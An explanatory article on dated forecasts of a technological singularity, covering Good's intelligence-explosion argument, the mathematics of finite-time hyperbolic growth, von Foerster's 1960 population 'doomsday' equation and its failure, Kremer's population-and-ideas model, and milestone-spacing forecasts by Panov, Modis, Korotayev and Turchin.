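# Dated forecasts of a technological singularity and rules of thumb for how long a civilisation survives it

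## What a singularity date claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a formula breaks down. Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to technology in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with fellow mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Since 1960, scientists, engineers and economists have predicted dates for such a point, and several of those dates have passed. Astronomers and philosophers have proposed rules of thumb for how long a civilisation with advanced technology survives.

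### One word, several events

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term, most of them variations on three ideas. Accelerating change is exponential or faster growth in technology, with the economy and society changing in step. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which smarter systems build still smarter ones. A prediction horizon is a limit on foresight, which the novelist Vernor Vinge described in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* as an "opaque wall across the future". Sandberg also lists infinite progress in finite time, though he says few people, if any, think it plausible. Another meaning on his list is almost the opposite, the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow.

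A date means something different under each definition of the singularity. A smooth exponential curve has no special moment, so anyone who dates accelerating change must first choose a threshold for the curve to cross. If the singularity is a limit to prediction, its date depends on who is predicting and what they are trying to predict. An intelligence explosion would be an event, though people could argue for years about when it began. Only an equation that reaches infinity gives an exact date, and that date is a property of the equation, not necessarily of the world it describes.

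The strong forms of these ideas also conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gave the example of someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. No one can make that forecast if such minds are unpredictable, and the old trend no longer holds if they speed up research.

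Recent usage is looser still. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as AI reaching the point where it can improve itself. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that by 6 December Altman had moved to "on the eve of the singularity", and notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought it evident that "we're in the early stages" (*Import AI 477*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders use the term for a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up.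 These statements may describe something real, but nobody can score them as forecasts, because no observation would show that the speaker had the date wrong.

### Good's argument

The intelligence explosion has the clearest argument behind it. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit this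 condition.

He also gave a date. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers splits the argument for a singularity into three steps. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person (AI+). Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse (AI++). Chalmers says each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or a deliberate effort to prevent it.

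Good's reasoning shows that each machine can improve on the last, but this doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the gains may shrink. If the first generation is 10% better than its designer, the next 5% better, the next 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Yudkowsky's version of the argument therefore needs a stronger premise, borrowed from nuclear chain reactions, that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

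Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) offered computer chess as evidence against that premise. Over more than thirty years, computing capacity and algorithms both improved exponentially, while playing strength on the Elo scale rose linearly. The example shows that huge increases in inputs can produce gains that look modest. But it is less decisive than it looks, because a gap of 100 Elo points always represents the same ratio of winning odds (an expected score of 64%), so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Whether intelligence is growing linearly, exponentially or faster depends partly on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

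### The mathematics of an end date

Let x be the thing that grows (population, output, computing speed), x0 its value now, and t the time in years. If growth is proportional to size,

dx/dt = kx,

the solution is x = x0 · exp(kt). This is exponential growth. The quantity doubles every 0.693/k years for ever, and it is finite at every date.

Now suppose that growth rises slightly faster than size:

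dx/dt = kx^(1+e), with e greater than 0.

(Here e is just a small positive number, unrelated to the base of natural logarithms.) Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − e·k·t.

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and hits zero at a definite time. At that time x is infinite:

t* = 1/(e · k · x0^e).

This is hyperbolic growth, with a finite-time singularity at t*. The present growth rate is k·x0^e, so the time remaining until t* is 1/(e·k·x0^e).

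Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 10% a year, so that k = 0.1.

| Year | Exponential (e = 0) | Hyperbolic, e = 0.1 | Hyperbolic, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite |
| 50 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 100 | 22,026 | infinite | – |

After ten years, the exponential curve and the curve with e = 0.1 differ by less than 6%, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Yet only the second curve has an end date, in year 100, and doubling e to 0.2 brings that date forward to year 50. A date read off a fitted curve therefore depends on a small exponent that the data may barely constrain.

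Growth can also be faster than exponential and still have no end date. In Kendiukhov's model (*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, 2020), the growth rate of AI depends on the intelligence of whoever is designing it. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of that intelligence, the result is a double exponential, an exponential inside an exponential, which is finite at every date. Sandberg shows that a small change to an equation can create an end date. Growth that follows dx/dt = (1 + log x)·x never reaches infinity, but it does so in finite time if the logarithm is squared. No record of technological progress is precise enough to tell the two apart.

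### Shrinking intervals

The same result needs no calculus. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which Chalmers quotes, supposes that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and that AIs as capable as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years,

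with infinitely many doublings inside them. This is the hyperbolic equation with e = 1 and k = 0.25, observed at each doubling. The figure of four years assumes that the researchers keep their old speed until each new generation is complete. If they speed up continuously, infinity arrives after 2/0.693, or about 2.9 years.

The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied at once that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why power should double every two subjective years. Both objections hold. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, researchers who work twice as fast will still need two calendar years for each doubling. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, conceded that the series illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. His 1996 essay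 also predicted a singularity by 2021, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay "obsolete".

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, had worked out a fuller version eleven years earlier, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), as a series of milestones. A general theory of problem solving (Milestone B) might take from 1 to 50 years. Self-improving programs and machines that read English would follow in another five or ten years. A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science (Milestone E) would come a few years later. Within about ten years of that, people would have built enough copies to match the whole community of computer scientists (Milestone F).

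At Milestone F the equations begin. Let c be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation turns money into artificial researchers. The second makes the rate of improvement in hardware proportional to the number of researchers, with A set so that the original community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Together they give

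dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and the squared term sends c to infinity. R = 1 means that one year's spending, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff found that infinity then comes after 4.62 years; at a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving the equation again gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38, a difference too small to matter.) A hundredfold cut in the budget delays the end less than fivefold.

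He estimated that the hardware for one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains would cost $100 billion. Halving every four years for forty years would bring that down to about $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and the "infinity point" follows about 11 years later. Counting from 1985, that is around 2036, provided that the software is ready. This is a large assumption because the range for Milestone B is wide. His intervals add up to a date between about 2022 and 2076 for the last milestone, a machine many times as capable as the computer science community.

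### What happens near the infinity

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are losing their validity nearby, so he did not expect an infinite number of computer scientists. He thought a hundredfold growth in the 11 years very likely, and made that his final milestone. The difference hardly affects the date in his model, because c passes 100 about six weeks before it becomes infinite. Kendiukhov uses the same property. People can disagree about how much machine intelligence counts as a singularity, but a curve that goes to infinity passes every candidate threshold, and passes all the high ones at almost the same time.

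The equation cannot hold all the way to the singularity. In Yudkowsky's series, the thirtieth doubling would require designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of processors in about an eighth of a second. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes the feedback loops by their delays: improving software requires time to train new models, and producing more chips requires new factories, which take longest. Physics also sets limits. Sandberg cites a bound of roughly 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram object a metre in size can hold, and notes that even expansion at the speed of light increases the reachable volume of space only as the cube of time.

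Some economists reject hyperbolic models of knowledge because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks that goes too far. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists still use it where those infinities don't arise. A growth model can fit the past and the near future well and then fail close to its singularity, where some factor the model omits takes over. The infinity is then a sign that one kind of growth must give way to another.

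So t* is best read as a deadline. If growth is hyperbolic, it must stop being so before t*, but the formula does not determine how long before or what comes next. World population followed a hyperbola for centuries, and the well-known fit that pointed to November 2026 had stopped working by the 1970s. In one model that Sandberg reviews, by Rein Taagepera, hyperbolic population growth gives way to saturation and probable decline if resources run out first, and to double-exponential growth if they do not. A slowdown, a collapse and a takeover by faster machines would all count as the change of regime.

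### Three different lengths of time

Forecasters often fail to distinguish between the date of human-level AI, the length of the takeoff (the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence), and the time that civilisation survives afterwards. The four years in Yudkowsky's series cover only the takeoff. They start when AI matches human researchers, and the series doesn't indicate when that will be. In 1998 he separately estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would take five years to build the AI, given computing power equal to a human brain, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

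Kendiukhov's worked example shows that an error in the predicted date of human-level AI need not affect the predicted length of the takeoff that follows. He assumes that human intelligence is 100 times the current level of AI, that AI doubles every 18 months, and that AI takes over its own development when it reaches the human level. It reaches that level in about 10 years, and its intelligence becomes infinite 2.16 years later. If human intelligence is actually 1,000 times the current level, AI takes five years longer to reach it, but the takeoff still lasts 2.16 years. Evidence that AI is improving faster than expected may therefore justify an earlier forecast for human-level AI without settling whether the takeoff lasts weeks or decades. Chalmers also treated the two periods separately in 2010, allowing centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each step after it.

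None of these equations includes survival time. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity as a break in history after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he considered a later date more dangerous. Rules for the lifetime of civilisations also measure from a different starting point. In the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, the longevity L is the number of years a civilisation can be detected from afar. For humanity, that period began with radio, long before anyone had built a machine that could design another.

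## The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The earliest of these forecasts concerned human population. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Its lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. The date was the finite-time singularity of an equation for world population. That date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The equation is still of interest because economists later found a reason why population might have followed such a curve, and the same reasoning suggests that AI could return growth to it.

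### Fitting the curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from ordinary population growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because animals in a crowded space compete for food. The result is an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. The three thought people were different. People communicate, so they can cooperate against natural hazards, and a larger population may cooperate more effectively. They therefore let a rise with N:

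a = a0 · N^(1/k),

which has the solution

N = K / (t0 − t)^k,

where t is the year and t0 the date at which N becomes infinite. To find the three unknown numbers they collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, discarded any that seemed to copy one another, and fitted the curve by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990.

Estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because the exponent is close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population (e is about 1.01 in the notation used earlier), and each doubling takes about half of the time left before t0. On the curve, the doubling time was 34 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it was five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

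Von Foerster and colleagues also estimated that, with the same equation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the uncertainty was about 10 years. The error shrank mostly because the date was getting nearer. As a share of the time remaining, it fell only from about a quarter to about a seventh.

### The birthday and the warning

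The fitted date is 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, which gives a range from May 2021 to May 2032. Even without that error, two decimal places only narrow the date to between 12 and 16 November. The choice of the 13th was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The date is also a Friday in 2026.

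Strictly, the passing of the doomsday date does not refute the equation, because its error range extends to 2032. The size of the population does refute it, because if the equation predicted an infinite population in May 2032 and its other two numbers stayed the same, there would be about 33 billion people today.

The article's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and the final part is about how to stop that growth. The three proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady at a chosen level. This would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, or a little over two children per family. They also mentioned space travel and taxes on large families, regretting only that nobody could give the space travellers a permit to come back. The press was less careful about the condition,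 and Science News' headline that month was *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

Critics wrote to the journal, which printed a group of letters in March 1961 with a reply from the three authors (the exchange is catalogued as Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), *Doomsday*). The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, who has read von Foerster's papers, describes the replies as spirited and notes that von Foerster never admitted to joking. He wrote a withering answer to one letter that he took for criticism, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke. For a demographer, the weak point of the equation is the quantity *a*, which combines births and deaths and has no upper limit. Cohen complained in 2026 that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

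That is fair to the equation but less fair to the article, which recommends exactly this. The economist Javier Birchenall discussed the forecast in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, published in *Science* in autumn 2026. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says Birchenall gives due credit to the model and its early successes but misses the humour. Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster, and recalls that von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules cannot describe people, and that humanity should act on population before the planet's limits did so. MacEachern is less sure that anyone can now tell what von Foerster intended. He considers whether the article was a warning, a satire of demographic fears or a mathematical trick, and adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician. A warning seems the best reading,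 because so much of the article is about prevention, though the authors clearly enjoyed writing it.

### Thirty good years

The equation predicted population well for some time after 1960. The actual figures below come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) up to 1990, DeLong (1998) for the late 1990s, and Hart's *News just in* (2026) for 2022. The growth columns give the average yearly rate over the following decade, except that the last two actual rates cover 1990 to 1998 and 1998 to 2022.

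| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1% | about 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6 (1998) | 4.6% | about 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 8 (2022) | infinite | – |

For three decades the formula underestimated the population, but never by much more than a tenth. It caught up around 1994, which is why Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, could report that the population was ahead of the forecast at the halfway point. After that the formula was soon far too high. It reached today's population of 8.3 billion in 2004, and by 2022, when there were 8 billion people, it gave 37 billion.

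The growth columns show that the forecast began to fail earlier, in the 1960s, when the growth rate peaked. A hyperbola needs a growth rate that keeps rising. But the population was already 8% above the curve in 1960 and rose further above it over the next ten years, so the curve didn't catch up until the 1990s. Someone who checked only the number of people would have called the forecast a success for about twenty years after growth had stopped following it.

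### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered little more than a hunch about cooperation to explain why population growth should speed up. Kremer, an economist, proposed a two-part mechanism. The first part, from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history any improvement in technology let the population grow until income per head was back at its old level. The second is that an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

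In symbols, let A be the level of technology and p the population. Ideas make technology grow at a rate proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p,

where g is research productivity per person. Because the available technology limits population, the growth rate of p is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of A. Put together, these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the 1960 equation with an exponent of 1.

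The physicist Carter (2022), in *Doomsday Revisited*, expresses the same regularity by counting lives. Roughly the same number of people, on the order of ten billion, have lived during each doubling of the population. The doublings have become faster as more people have been alive at once. On this view, technological progress should be measured against the number of people who have lived, and it seems to speed up only because we measure it against years.

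Kremer tested the idea on 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. The early figures are rough. His main source for them, the historical estimates of McEvedy and Jones, puts the population in the year 1 at 170 million, while the 1960 formula gives 95 million, so the 7% fit depends partly on which estimates one uses. Kremer also found the general acceleration in three other sets of estimates, so it doesn't depend on that choice.

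He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Chance alone would produce this order once in 120 times. The model predicts population densities less well than it predicts the order. When set to match the Old World in 1500, it gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, against an estimate of 0.36. With only five regions, which also differ in land and climate, the comparison can't establish that population was the cause.

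### How the loop broke

The Malthusian half of the mechanism failed. Kremer points out that population can grow only so fast, while the growth rate of technology in his model keeps rising. Eventually technology outpaces population, and people become richer. Extra income at first means more surviving children, but at higher incomes parents have fewer children because their time is more valuable and education costs more. Population growth in his model therefore slows without famine or collapse. In 1993, almost exactly when the curve and the population crossed, he described the date forecast in 1960 as "presumably in jest" and expected growth to keep slowing.

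Women had five children on average in 1960 and now have about 2.2, according to Hart. Births per thousand people have halved, from 32 a year to 16. This is very nearly the cut that the "peoplo-stat" was meant to achieve, though nobody built one. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity is probably below replacement level for the first time. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, the economist Fernández-Villaverde (2026) finds that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. He attributes it to modern life, which makes it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third.

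Falling birth rates are only part of the explanation. If the population had kept growing at the 2% a year of the 1960s, the fastest rate in Kremer's table, there would now be about 11.4 billion people. The drop in fertility therefore explains why there are 8.3 billion people instead of 11.4 billion, but not why the population is nowhere near the infinity the formula forecast. At the 1960 birth rate, the population would have grown by 3.2% a year even if nobody had died, and the formula's growth rate passed 3.2% in 1996. The limits of human reproduction would have made the population depart from the formula within a few years of when it actually did, whatever parents had decided.

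### Researchers who are not born

The Slate Star Codex blog post "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" applies this history to AI. Its author, Scott Alexander, credits most of the ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that for thousands of years the world economy doubled in less and less time, on a trend that would have reached infinity early in the 21st century. The doubling times stopped shrinking around 1960 because population growth had stopped accelerating, and so had growth in the number of inventors. Machines had replaced much human labour by then, but "tractors can't invent things". Wealth used to produce more food, which supported more people, who came up with more ideas, but the modern economy has no equally dependable way to turn money into researchers. AI might provide one, in which case hyperbolic growth could return even if the AI were not much smarter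 than people.

Alexander's timing is about right for population, whose growth peaked in the 1960s. The link to the economy is harder to establish because other things changed too. Alexander acknowledges that a rising share of people became researchers even as population growth slowed, and that new discoveries became harder to make. The long history of world output is not separate evidence for the theory, because DeLong built his output series by combining Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per head, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). For the long period when income per head barely changed, the series therefore mostly tracks population.

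The claim about AI can be checked with a more general equation that Kremer took from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g · R^u · A^v.

Here R is the number of researchers (for Kremer, simply the population), u measures how much additional researchers help, and v measures how much earlier discoveries help. If v is below 1, steady growth in technology needs a growing supply of researchers. Kremer estimated u = 1.2 and v = 0.4 from rough figures for modern growth and the long historical pattern. With these values, if the number of researchers rises by 1% a year, technology grows at a steady 2% a year and there is no singularity.

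Now suppose that the researchers are AIs, bought with a fixed share of the world's output, and that output rises in proportion to technology. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(u+v), with u + v = 1.6.

This is hyperbolic growth with e = 0.6, so on Kremer's numbers Alexander is right. If technology is growing at 2% a year when the AIs take over, it reaches infinity in 1/(0.6 × 0.02), or about 83, years. If their arrival also multiplies the research workforce by ten, growth jumps to about 32% a year and the time falls to about five years. If the AIs largely duplicate one another's work, so that u is 0.5, the exponents add up to 0.9 and technology never reaches infinity. Kremer's values are too rough to tell which of these cases applies.

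A reader objected that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed, but doubted that this would be enough, because a second AI assistant adds much less than the first. In the equation, an assistant that triples every researcher's productivity raises g. Growth triples at first, then drifts back towards 2% as discoveries get harder, because the number of researchers is still rising by only 1% a year. To restart hyperbolic growth, AI has to keep raising R as the economy grows.

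## Dates from the spacing of historical milestones

World population is one of several series that seem to have followed a hyperbola. Another group of forecasters lists turning points in the history of life and society, such as the first stone tools, farming and the steam engine, and finds that the intervals between them get shorter. If the intervals keep shrinking by the same factor, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, just as Yudkowsky's infinitely many doublings fitted into four years.

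### Panov's list

*Scaling law of the biological evolution and the hypothesis of the self-consistent* (Panov, 2005) lists 19 "biospheric revolutions". The first is the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, and the last two are steam and electricity (1830) and the information revolution (1950). Panov, a physicist in Moscow, took much of the human part of the list from the historian Igor Diakonov. In 1994 Diakonov noticed that the phases of history were getting shorter and inferred a "singularity of history" in the near future, but he did not estimate how fast they shrank. In 1996 the economist Graeme Snooks proposed that each major transformation of life took a third as long as the one before, a rule summarised in *As Big as it Gets*.

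Panov wrote the pattern as

t_n = t* − T/a^n,

where t_n is the date of event number n, T is the length of the whole period, a is the factor by which each wait shrinks, and t* is the finite-time singularity on which the events converge. On a logarithmic scale, the time left before t* falls in a straight line as n rises, so fitting a line gives both a and t*. He found a = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

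There is a quicker way to get a date. If the last wait was D years, the remaining waits are D/a, D/a² and so on, and they add up to D/(a − 1). From 1830 to 1950 is 120 years, so

t* = 1950 + 120/(2.67 − 1) = 2022.

The next revolutions would come around 1995, 2012, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then months apart, then days. Panov's own date is 18 years earlier because he fitted his line to all 19 events, while this calculation uses only the last two.

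The factor of 2.67 is an average of ratios between successive intervals, and these vary widely. If each event is dated to the middle of its range, the interval between the spread of the apes and the first hominids was seven times as long as the next one, while the interval before standardised stone tools was only 1.1 times as long as the next. The geometric average of all the ratios is 2.69, which depends only on the first interval (2.5 billion years), the last (120 years) and the number of steps between them.

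Panov called his list a hypothesis and thought the formula unsuitable for serious prediction of the far future. He said each date could move by up to 30% of its distance from the present without harming the analysis. That margin is reasonable for a line fitted across four billion years, but not for the quick calculation from 1830 and 1950. Moving those two dates by up to 30% can put the end date anywhere from 1964 to 2080.

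Panov mainly used the rule to look backwards. Extended one step before the origin of life, it implies 5 to 7 billion years of chemical evolution, which is longer than the Earth has existed. The evidence he cites leaves less than 0.2 billion years for this on Earth. He concluded that the chemistry took place on older planets and that life came to Earth from space. A simpler conclusion is that the rule was wrong by a factor of about 30 when he extended it beyond the data.

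### Korotayev's reanalysis

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared Panov's list with 27 milestones that the forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled in Geneva. For each event he divided one by the number of years until the next, which gives a rate of milestones per year. The best fits were close to

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list, and

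rate = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

In both, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left before the singularity, so milestones come about once a century when it is two hundred years away and about once a millennium when it is two thousand years away. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) repeats the analysis with the same dates. The hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in Modis's list, while an exponential accounts for 28%. Kurzweil, who used the list in *The Singularity Is Near*, had called the pattern exponential.

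Modis's last milestone, which he dated to 1995, is the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. If the pattern had continued, the next four would have come around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The first date matches the start of the deep learning boom rather well. The others are harder to judge because historians usually need decades to agree on which events were turning points.

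### Hindsight and memory

The obvious weakness is that people choose the events in hindsight. Korotayev had serious doubts about this himself, and complained about the selection, descriptions and dates on both lists. He changed his mind because Modis and Panov had worked separately, from entirely different sources, and only one event has nearly the same name and date on both lists. It's therefore unlikely that either man tuned his list to produce the curve.

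But the compilers may all have favoured recent events, because people remember these in more detail and older rocks and ruins have had longer to disappear. Suppose a compiler picks as many events from the last 100 years as from the 900 before that, and as many again from the 9,000 before that. The rate of events is then inversely proportional to their age, which gives a hyperbola that goes to infinity in the year the compiler wrote the list. Two people could choose different events and still get the same curve. Panov first presented his calculations in 2003, and his fit put the singularity in 2004.

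The closeness of the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. An event 66 million years ago can't have a gap of more than 66 million years after it, so on any list, long gaps can only follow old events. For about twenty events placed at random along the same logarithmic scale, a hyperbola would typically still account for about 96% of the variation. The real lists are more regular than that, but the extra regularity could come from history or from compilers who like to space their events evenly.

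The best reply uses population, which nobody has to select the way they select milestones. Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev reports, found that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from each of Panov's revolutions to the next. On von Foerster's hyperbola, whenever population grows by some factor, the time left before the singularity shrinks by almost the same factor, which is Panov's rule. The revolutions in the human part of the list may therefore mark equal multiplications of population, in which case the acceleration would not be an effect of memory. This argument doesn't cover the billions of years before humans.

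The acceleration can disappear if milestones are defined differently. *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* uses changes in the structure of societies as milestones and finds them evenly spaced, 1,893 years apart. It dates its singularity, the transition to a single global society, to AD 3930.

### The width of the error

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, offer a mechanism for the hyperbola. New things arise as combinations of existing ones, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of things, M:

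dM/dt = v · exp(bM).

The rate of new events then grows in proportion to its own square, which is the hyperbolic equation with e = 1. They refitted the two lists and got dates of 2058 ± 18 for Modis's and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's. These dates are 42 years apart, compared with two years for Korotayev's fits to the same lists.

Part of the difference arises because Modis counted his dates back from 2000, while Bellina and colleagues mistakenly counted them back from 2020, which moves the internet milestone to 2015. Correcting this changes the 2058 date to 2038. The rest comes mainly from their method, which makes each curve pass exactly through the last interval, so one gap of 40 or 45 years has a large influence on the result. They acknowledge that the date depends strongly on where the data end.

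The table lists these dates and two more from the quick sum with a = 2.67. One is calculated by adding the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, an event in the Russian version of Panov's paper. The other is from *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021), which takes 1991 and 2012 as the latest turning points.

| Events | Calculation | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's list | Panov's fit | 2004 ± 15 |
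| Panov's list | Interval 1830–1950 | 2022 |
| Panov's list with 1991 | Interval 1950–1991 | 2016 |
| Panov's list with 1991 | Bellina and colleagues' fit | 2016 ± 3 |
| Panov's list with 1991 | Korotayev's fit | 2027 |
| Turchin's revision | Interval 1991–2012 | 2024.6 |
| Modis's list | Korotayev's fit | 2029 |
| Modis's list | Bellina and colleagues' fit | 2058 ± 18 (2038 ± 18 corrected) |

The stated errors are too small because they measure only how far the points scatter around one curve. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of list, end point and fitting method. For example, a forecast of 2016 with an error of three years excludes 2027, which Korotayev obtained from the same events.

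Bellina and colleagues also argue that real events come one at a time, and that a model with separate steps never reaches infinity. This is true if each step lasts a fixed time, such as a year. In their own example, though, each step lasts until the next milestone, which gives milestones in 2045 and 2065. Each wait is about two-thirds of the one before, so the waits still have a finite sum, and they run out around 2103. (All three dates fall 20 years earlier after the same correction.)

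### Convergence near 2030

Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, collected several hyperbolic forecasts and argued that they converge around 2030. His table includes a date of 2040 from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who extrapolated it in 2006 from a list of events similar to Panov's.

| Forecast | Original date | Turchin's update | Human-level AI and the start of turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
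| Von Foerster, 1960 | 2026 | – | – |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | 2030 | – |
| Panov and Diakonov | 2004 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | 2040 | 2036 | 2030 |
| Mean | 2019–2025 | 2030 | 2025 |

The dates agree mostly when averaged. The updated dates are 2024, 2030 and 2036, and 2030 is just the last year of Vinge's window. The original dates spanned 36 years. Von Foerster's forecast has no update, and population had stopped following its curve decades earlier.

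The update to Panov's forecast also shows how a rule of this kind can stay in use after its predicted dates pass. When Turchin continued the series from 1830 and 1950, he got revolutions in 1994 and 2011, which he matched to the rise of the internet and of neural networks. This put the singularity in 2021. Moving the latest events to 1991 and 2012 postponed it to 2024.6. By late 2021, the only sign of acceleration he could point to was the Covid pandemic, which had changed how people lived. The postponed date has now passed too. Taking the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the next turning point after 2012 would give 2029. The formula always adds 0.6 of the latest interval to the date of the latest event, so a late milestone only postpones the predicted singularity.

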